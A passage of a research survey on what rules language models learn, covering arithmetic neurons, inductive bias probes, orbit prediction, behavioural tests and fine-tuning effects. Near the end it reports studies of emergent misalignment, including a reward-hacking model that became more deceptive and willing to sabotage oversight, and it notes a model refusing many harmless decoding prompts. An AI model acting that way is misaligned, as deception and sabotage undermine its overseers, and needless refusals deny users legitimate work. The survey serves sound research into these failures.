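In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this more systematically. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare sums, as word problems and as Python code, and ranked the most important neurons for each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when they were longer. The models therefore seem to have a small core of neurons for arithmetic in every format, and others whose importance depends on the format. The shared neurons mostly followed the same type of heuristic in each format.

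Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes. The researchers conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, and that the model doesn't have a separate circuit for each format.

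The result is good evidence that the neurons have the same effect in each format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because these neurons help produce the answer, and copying their activity from a run with the same numbers largely copies the answer too. They must have received the wrong input from earlier in the network, perhaps from the part that processes the word problem.

The study builds on the methods of Nikankin and colleagues. It examines Llama3-8B, which they also used, and two smaller models released a few months later. The researchers chose Llama 3 models because these represent every number up to 999 as one token, which makes the neurons easier to study. There is still no agreed general account of how language models do arithmetic, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes finding one as an open problem.

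### Testing how a model extrapolates

Tracing requires access to a model's internal activity and a lot of interpretation. The three researchers who surveyed people's expectations of language models have since developed a method that avoids both, called an inductive bias probe. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases the probe on the idea that a small amount of data fits many rules, so the rule a model uses to generalise from it reveals the model's inductive bias.

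One example is a walk along a line of five positions. Every walk starts at position 1, and each token means a step left, a step right or staying in place. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A model that has learned the structure of this world should treat the two walks alike when it learns something new about them.

The researchers first trained a model to predict the next token of such walks. They then assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled walks. They did this 100 times with different labels, each time starting from the same pretrained model, and recorded the labels that each fine-tuned copy gave to new walks. If $\hat m(x)$ is the label that a copy gives to walk $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the position where the walk ends, the two measures are based on

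$$\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

The first measure is high if the model treats walks with the same end point alike, and the second is high if it tells different end points apart. A good model should score high on both, since one that gave every walk the same label would score perfectly on the first. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 means no information and 1 means perfect. They ran the same test on the board game Othello, where $\phi$ is the arrangement of pieces.

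| Pretrained model | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All three models chose a legal next move at least 99.6% of the time in both worlds, so their predictions did not reveal these differences.

In Othello, the models tended to group boards by which moves were legal. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later,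 but a transformer still has access to all the earlier moves at that point, so it has less need to keep track of the whole board.

The probe is an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into a ratio and report that models with a better ratio adapt better to new tasks about the Othello board. But they give the correlations without a plus or minus sign. When we recalculate them from the paper's scores, the correlations with accuracy are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so models with a better ratio tended to be less accurate. The main reason is an untrained recurrent network that treats nearly every pair of games differently, which gives it an excellent ratio and poor accuracy. Pretraining also made the transformer much more accurate on all three tasks while lowering its ratio. The two scores are more informative separately,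 and a low score doesn't mean the model learned nothing useful.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result of the paper is about planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

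They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

In the inductive bias probe, however, the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and it often made similar predictions for very different orbits and different predictions for similar ones. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force, its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. They then looked for the law behind these predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$,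 which does not depend on the distance to the sun.

The model can't fairly be expected to work out the force from the orbit alone. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around the sun, so the model doesn't need to track it to predict the next token. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, leaving distance as the only variable. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where both masses affect the motion. That model did no better, and its formula for the force was $F\propto m_1/e^r$.

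As a control, the researchers made predictions with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on these predictions found Newton's law all five times, which shows that the procedure works when the predictions are accurate. When they are inaccurate, the program still has to return some formula, so the five strange laws may be formulas fitted to the model's errors. There is strong evidence that the model didn't extrapolate by Newton's law, but only weak evidence that it had several laws of its own.

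Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three language models that were advanced in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. Newer models may well do better.

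### How the law appeared

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*. After they made three changes to the setup, a transformer did represent the force.

The first problem they found was the bins. Each bin starts out as an unrelated token, so the model has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best straight-line reading of a coordinate from its token had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model that doesn't know exactly where the planet is can't work out its distance from the sun. In tests on simple waves, the error in this map grew with the number of bins $V$ and shrank with the number of training tokens $D$:

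$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the coordinates as plain numbers and training it to minimise the squared error of its predicted next position.

This introduced another difficulty, because small errors built up when the model predicted a long path from its own earlier predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best models that used bins.

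Even then, the model had learned Kepler's ellipses. When it received 100 earlier positions, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to its internal activity) predicted the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The last change limited the model to two positions, which raised the $R^2$ for the force to about 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipse to about 0.9.

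We can see why from a standard approximation. If $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $\vec a_t$ is the planet's acceleration, then for small time steps

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions has to work out something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit the curve instead.

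So transformers can represent the force after training only on orbits, and the original failure came at least partly from the way the researchers presented the data. But the last change, shortening the context to two positions, didn't improve the model's predictions. Models with longer contexts had lower errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The training objective favoured Kepler's rule over Newton's, which physicists were hoping for, and the researchers got Newton's by removing information that Kepler's rule needs. To choose a context of two positions, they also had to know that Newton's law depends only on the recent past. They consider this a mild and general assumption, though it would be hard to make for a domain whose laws nobody knows.

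The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that their model contains information about the force. They didn't fine-tune it to see whether it would use that information on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. They also used simpler orbits, with one planet and a sun that always had the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position.

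### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce badly organised networks even when their outputs are perfect. The paper calls a representation fractured if the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms in different contexts, such as counting apples in one way and bricks in another. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. The paper compares such a network to untidy software full of copied code. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea has a single mechanism and separate ideas don't affect each other.

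Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each generation. Each picture is drawn by a small neural network that takes a pixel's position as input and gives its colour as output. One of the pictures was a skull. Kumar, Clune and their co-authors took a network with the same layout, gave it random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the copy looks identical to the original.

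The two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and some neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes or the mouth. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the bred network, the mouth could widen or one eye could close, and the picture still looked like a skull. Doing the same in the copy produced meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still disagree once someone intervenes on them.

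The copy was still less orderly than the original when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They viewed the network's activity along other directions and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy's pictures became incoherent, while the original's varied in sensible ways.

More seriously, the skull may be a poor model of language. The copy trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise, and encoding the symmetry had no benefit. A language model has to predict text it hasn't seen, with far fewer neurons than there are possible sentences. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that models trained on massive datasets are under extreme pressure to break their knowledge into separate parts, because otherwise they couldn't fit enough of it into a limited space.

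The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause, because the bred network differs from the copy in its algorithm, in growing from a smaller network and in having people choose which pictures to develop. Kumar and colleagues suspect the use of a single fixed target, but they don't claim that gradient descent must always have this effect. The concern about fixed targets goes back to Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. In a blog post, Emerging Scholars (2025) doubts the comparison with biology that supports the hopeful half of the argument. Many traits in humans and other large animals depend on many genes each, which looks more entangled than modular, so evolution may not tend towards tidy representations either.

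Kumar and colleagues' first example from a language model is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but said three times out of three that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. They take this as evidence that it used different mechanisms for different objects. The later work on Llama 3 makes this inference doubtful, since those models also failed in one format and succeeded in another while using the same core neurons. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures become rarer in larger models, but reply that the skull example shows how a network can be fractured without making any mistakes. That is possible, but then only evidence from inside the models can test the hypothesis. For arithmetic, this evidence is mixed. The models split addition into a great many pieces, but they use many of the same pieces in every context researchers have tried.

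### Where the rule came from

A finished model contains little information about why it learned its rule. Models might have learned the bag of heuristics, for example, because cross-entropy doesn't depend on how they reach the right answer, because their tokens hide the digits, or because gradient descent finds simple patterns first. Any of these causes would produce the same neurons. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier studies of trained models on these grounds, which is why they tracked how models learn arithmetic during training.

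Nikankin and colleagues examined earlier checkpoints of one model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method. But they started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so their analysis begins after the model had learned to calculate. Similarly, we don't know when the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku developed. The finished model is consistent with the rough path developing before the precise one, as we would guess from the small models that learned the highest digit first, or with the two developing together.

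Results also depend on the tool. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Two late attention heads are causally redundant in this task, but they seem to contribute strongly to the answer when examined with the logit lens, which translates internal activity directly into scores for tokens. Someone who relied on the logit lens alone would have included them in the explanation. Linear probes have a similar weakness, because they can find information that the model never uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

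Random seeds affect both the second network, which picks out features, and the language model itself. Barez and colleagues list the instability of features across seeds among the known problems with sparse autoencoders, a common type of feature-finding network. Small language models trained on the same sentences with different seeds can learn opposite rules of grammar, but the tracing studies examine one released copy of each model. The four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied all used heuristics, which suggests that the general method is common. Nobody has trained several copies of a large model to find out whether they would all learn the same heuristics.

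## Behavioural tests of large language models

Tracing a model's computation requires access to its weights, and most companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that behaviour is then often the only evidence outsiders have. Researchers therefore use conflict tests and similar methods to infer a model's rule from its mistakes.

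### Likely and unlikely answers

In a shift-cipher test that McCoy and colleagues ran in 2023, GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable messages but only 13% of improbable ones. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A program that decoded letter by letter might get some letters wrong, but it would be unlikely to produce a different fluent sentence. GPT-4 decoded the sentence correctly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

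GPT-4 is now obsolete, and these tests mostly asked for an immediate answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought (2024)* examined GPT-4's answers when it wrote out its steps. Suppose a model decodes a shift cipher by stepping through the alphabet for each letter, and gets 1% of the steps wrong. It would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time with a shift of 1, but only 40% of the time with a shift of 13, which takes the most steps because the model can go in either direction. GPT-4's accuracy did generally fall as the shift grew, which suggests that it made mistakes in the steps. But its accuracy rose sharply at 13, and it was still better at probable messages. No single rule fits all three results, so GPT-4 seems to have combined a noisy version of the expected procedure with familiarity and guessing.

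OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It did nearly as well on rare versions of common tasks as on the common versions. For instance, it formed acronyms correctly from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens of hidden reasoning on the second letters. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with "i", o1 was clearly worse at reverse alphabetical order than at the usual order. Its training had therefore greatly reduced the effect of familiarity without removing it.

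Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest recent equivalent for frontier models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways, including reversing the words and writing the text in a zigzag cipher. Each prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well, but some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, so its failures are weak evidence that it could not decode them.

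This is good evidence that some frontier models can now follow an unfamiliar decoding procedure, since misreading one number usually changes the answer to a mathematics problem. However, every prompt decoded to a fluent, published problem, so a model could have corrected decoding mistakes using its knowledge of likely text or of the problem itself. Golikov and colleagues did not include improbable messages, so we can't tell whether the gap that McCoy and colleagues found has closed.

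Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used ciphers to measure what models prefer when they have no evidence. They showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Their method treats the model's preference for answer $k$ over a reference answer $K$ as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_K}=u_k+\delta_k+\text{noise}$$

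Here $\delta_k$ is the evidence in the prompt and $u_k$ is a preference that stays the same across prompts. Random letters provide no evidence, so only $u_k$ remains. All three models strongly preferred some shifts. Gemma 3 4B mostly chose a single one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. The strings had no right answer, so the experiment measures which shifts the models prefer when they have to guess, not how often they make mistakes.

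### Familiar sentence patterns

A model might also recognise the grammatical form of a question and answer as if it were the kind of question that usually has that form. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, the template for "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

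They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one template for each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre. They then changed the words but kept the template, or used a template that belonged to another subject. The 13-billion-parameter model gave these shares of correct answers:

| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
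| Same as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The example that received the most attention was "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model might still answer "France". Adam Zewe wrote in MIT News that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. The table supports this for questions altered with antonyms, but not for those altered with random words of the same parts of speech, which the three model sizes answered correctly only 13% to 24% of the time.

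The researchers also used neutral wording, such as a statement that one thing has "a fundamental association with" another, to avoid giving other hints. In a sentence about Paris, the missing word could then be France or Europe. This made the template unusually useful, because it was the main clue in training to which kind of fact to supply. A model that relied on it had learned its data correctly. The results show that models can learn to associate sentence patterns with subjects, but they do not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

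Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on instructions from a public fine-tuning collection. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 0.69 for templates they classed as familiar and 0.36 for the others. But they classed a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Any model sensitive to wording would tend to do worse on templates it had already failed, whether or not it linked them to a subject. GPT-4o also scored 0.89 on a logical inference task when the instructions contained random words but 0.44 when they contained synonyms, which a template shortcut doesn't explain. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know its training data. They did not test reasoning models.

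### Longer word problems

Zhong's group tested whether existing language models were brittle in the same way as its small arithmetic models. Zhao and colleagues took word problems that involve adding several numbers from GSM8K, a school-level set, and turned them into 50 templates. In one, a man sells DVDs to a series of customers. The researchers added one to six clauses of the form "his next $m$ customers buy $k$ DVDs each", each of which added a term to the sum. All ten open models, including those trained for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. The models often left out a term or counted one twice.

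The decline alone is weak evidence of an unexpected rule. If a model follows the right procedure but mishandles 2% of terms, it will get 94% of three-term sums right and 83% of nine-term sums. People also make more mistakes on longer sums. The omitted and repeated terms are more informative because they resemble the mixing errors of the small sorting models, but people also make these mistakes when they add carelessly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that the large models work the same way as the small ones.

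A longer response can also reduce accuracy, even when the problem is unchanged. In another test by Golikov and colleagues, open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on a mathematics problem after solving several unrelated ones in the same response. Frontier models were less affected.

Newer models also no longer show some of the older failures. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered 100 GSM8K problems that earlier researchers had used to show large drops in accuracy. With distracting information, accuracy collapsed in GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the three models compared, but not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

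### What the new proofs imply

Results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against the claim that language models are generally brittle. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. In late 2026, the strongest models proved other theorems that had been open for many years, and proof-checking software verified the proofs. Models also score close to the maximum on older reasoning tests such as GSM8K and AIME.

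A model can't copy the proof of an open theorem from its training text, because the text doesn't contain one. It may combine known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it has to apply them correctly in a new setting. A shortcut that works only on familiar problems would soon fail there, and a proof checker rejects proofs that only look plausible. These models must therefore have learned rules of mathematical reasoning that hold well beyond their training examples. GPT-4's failures give no reason to doubt this.

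The proofs are weaker evidence about how reliably the models follow those rules, because a checker can reject any number of failed attempts. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts. The published proof would be just as valid as one from a system that succeeds every time. Most everyday questions have no checker, and the user sees only one attempt.

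A correct proof also does not show that the model found it as a person would. The small network that adds by rotation always gets the right answer, using a rule no one would have expected. Mathematical success is evidence that models have learned exact rules, but not that they have learned the rules people expect.

### Better answers or different rules?

Reasoning traces, tools and reinforcement learning could improve a model's answers either by giving it a better rule or by correcting the output of the old one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by asking models for their rules as well as their answers (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Each of their 480 puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids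 as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour.

With Python tools and a medium amount of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to keep the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. People couldn't have taken that shortcut because they saw colours rather than numbers.

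More reasoning improved both o3's answers and the rules it stated, which is some evidence that reasoning changes the rule it finds. Python tools made little difference when the puzzles were in text. When o3 received them as images, tools raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, and it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It had often found the right rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy can therefore understate how often a model finds the intended rule, and it can also overstate this when the model uses a shortcut.

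These findings depend on the models' own descriptions of their rules. Beger and colleagues found that the models' answers matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked, but this doesn't prove that the rules produced the answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in a sum, but its internal activity showed a different method. Beger and colleagues also didn't test models newer than o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

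Tests on more recent models give mixed results:

- *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that letting Claude Haiku 4.5 write and run code repeatedly did not make it more robust than plain reasoning when the names and numbers in word problems changed. Code can correct a calculation, but it doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong calculation.
- In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with and without its thinking mode on clean text. With typing errors, thinking mode lost 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop of any frontier setup in the study. The sample was only 100, and some typing errors may have removed information that the model needed.
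- *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what programs would do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original tests. On altered versions, GPT-5.2 fell by 19.5 points while Gemini 3 Pro stayed the same.

The last comparison shows that a frontier model can reach 99% accuracy with a fragile rule, but that a model need not be fragile.

### The car wash

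A question that spread on social media in February 2026 tests whether a model accounts for an unstated condition. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

A model that answers "drive" may still not have considered this. It could simply regard driving as the safer answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing a word or two removes the condition. For example, carrying a couch requires a vehicle, but carrying a lamp may not. If $C$ is the choice that the condition demands, they measure

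$$S=P(C\mid\text{condition applies})-P(C\mid\text{condition removed}).$$

A model that always chooses $C$ gets every question of the usual kind right, but its $S$ is zero.

| | Chooses $C$ when it should | Chooses $C$ when it needn't | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
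| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the usual questions, partly because it tends to choose the cautious option. The best models still score close to the human raters, although the raters' own score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which most raters agreed. Telling four of the models to think step by step changed $S$ by at most 0.013. Some of them already reason by default, so the instruction may have added little.

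Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 newer models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 avoided it 27.1% of the time, and in another 44% of cases it noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. The researchers chose requests that had made a strong model fail, so the failure rates are much higher than in everyday use. Models that had noticed the problem but gone along with the request could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading context.

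These results suggest that reasoning helps most when the model can write out the steps of a procedure, such as decoding a cipher. The written steps then become part of the rule that produces the answer, even if the model predicts each step using heuristics. Reasoning is less useful when the hard part is deciding which facts matter. None of these tests isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because models trained with it also differ from older ones in their data, size and use of written reasoning.

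### One mistake, several explanations

Behavioural tests can rule out a proposed rule more easily than they can identify the one a model actually uses. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time but lists of 29 only 17% of the time. The difference could come from a preference for common numbers or from rounding a rough estimate. Both would favour 30, because round numbers are also common. Testing many lengths, rather than a single pair, could separate these explanations.

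Even a correct answer can have several explanations. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models and compared the car wash with a trip for coffee. A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would recommend driving there just as strongly at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B answered the original question correctly because its preference for walking was already weak. Several internal mechanisms could produce this pattern of answers.

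Similar scores can also hide different behaviour. Cheng and colleagues asked models questions about social groups without giving the information needed to answer them, so the right response was "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion. On disability, it seldom chose "unknown", and its guesses went both with and against the stereotype. On religion, it usually chose "unknown", but its other answers tended to follow the stereotype. A developer would need to correct overconfidence on disability and stereotyping on religion.

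Failures in related models are not necessarily separate evidence. In a small informal test, the blogger chorrocks found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking turned off (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). The four models probably inherited the answer from a common source.

To trace a mistake to its cause, researchers also need to know what the model was trained on. A model may now answer the car-wash question correctly because its training data included online discussion of it, and the word problems used to test Claude Haiku 4.5 were public before its training ended. Researchers could explain OLMo-2's early choices between countries because they could count how often its training text mentioned each one. They can't do this for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6, whose developers have not released the training data.

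## Unexpected rules from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't see the strongest models' training data, but they can train a finished model a little further on their own data and see what changes. Developers do the same on a much larger scale. A small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the new data, and the model often learns a different rule from the one the trainer intended.

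### What later training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but usually counts only the tokens of the model's reply. The main difference is the data. A fine-tuning set may consist of 6,000 examples on one subject, so the training loss doesn't constrain the model's answers on other subjects. Its answers about cooking, for example, depend on the model before fine-tuning and on how the changes that fit the 6,000 examples carry over to that subject.

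Reinforcement learning has no correct tokens to copy. The model writes a whole answer $y$, a grader (often another model) gives it a score $R(y)$, and training raises the average score:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]$$

The score is a single number for an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long, and it doesn't indicate which feature of the answer earned it. We can see the consequence in a simplified model. Describe each answer by features $f_k(y)$, such as whether it is playful or whether it mentions a goblin, and let the model's probability for an answer be proportional to $\exp(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(y))$. The gradient is then exactly a covariance:

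$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k}=\mathrm{Cov}(f_k,R)$$

Training therefore makes a feature more common if it occurs more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones, whether or not it affected the score. Suppose that half of a model's answers are playful, and that the grader gives playful answers 1 point and the rest 0. If 20% of the playful answers and 4% of the others mention a goblin, then 12% of all answers mention one, and 10% both mention one and earn the point. The covariance between goblins and reward is 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.04, which is positive, so training makes goblins more common even though mentioning them doesn't affect the score.

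### From insecure code to general harm

Emergent misalignment, which surprised many experts, first appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues released their experiments in February 2025 and extended them in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and receives code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or explanation.

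The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

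Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this misalignment, so training on code alone isn't the cause. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for educational purposes. The model learned to write the same replies without becoming comparably misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not only the content of its messages.

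The control shows that the request matters, but attributing its effect to intent is an interpretation. The size of the training signal could also explain the difference. After a request for vulnerable code, a model probably already assigns that code a high probability, so the loss is low and fine-tuning changes little. The same code is much less likely when nobody asked for it, so fine-tuning more strongly reinforces anything that makes harmful replies more probable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

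Other kinds of data have the same effect. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers on one subject, and in many cases the model became misaligned on others. This matters because the training replies in the supervised experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up detailed clues from its writing. A score carries far less information. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps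 because the model already has a representation of it. Not every bad reward led to broad misalignment, however. When they trained a model that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, it only became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But this does not explain why models without such training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with no post-training. The exact rate they measured in that model means little, because it answered every question with code after fine-tuning. They therefore had to place their questions inside a small web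 program, where some answers could count both as insecure code and as misalignment.

### Why the general rule might win

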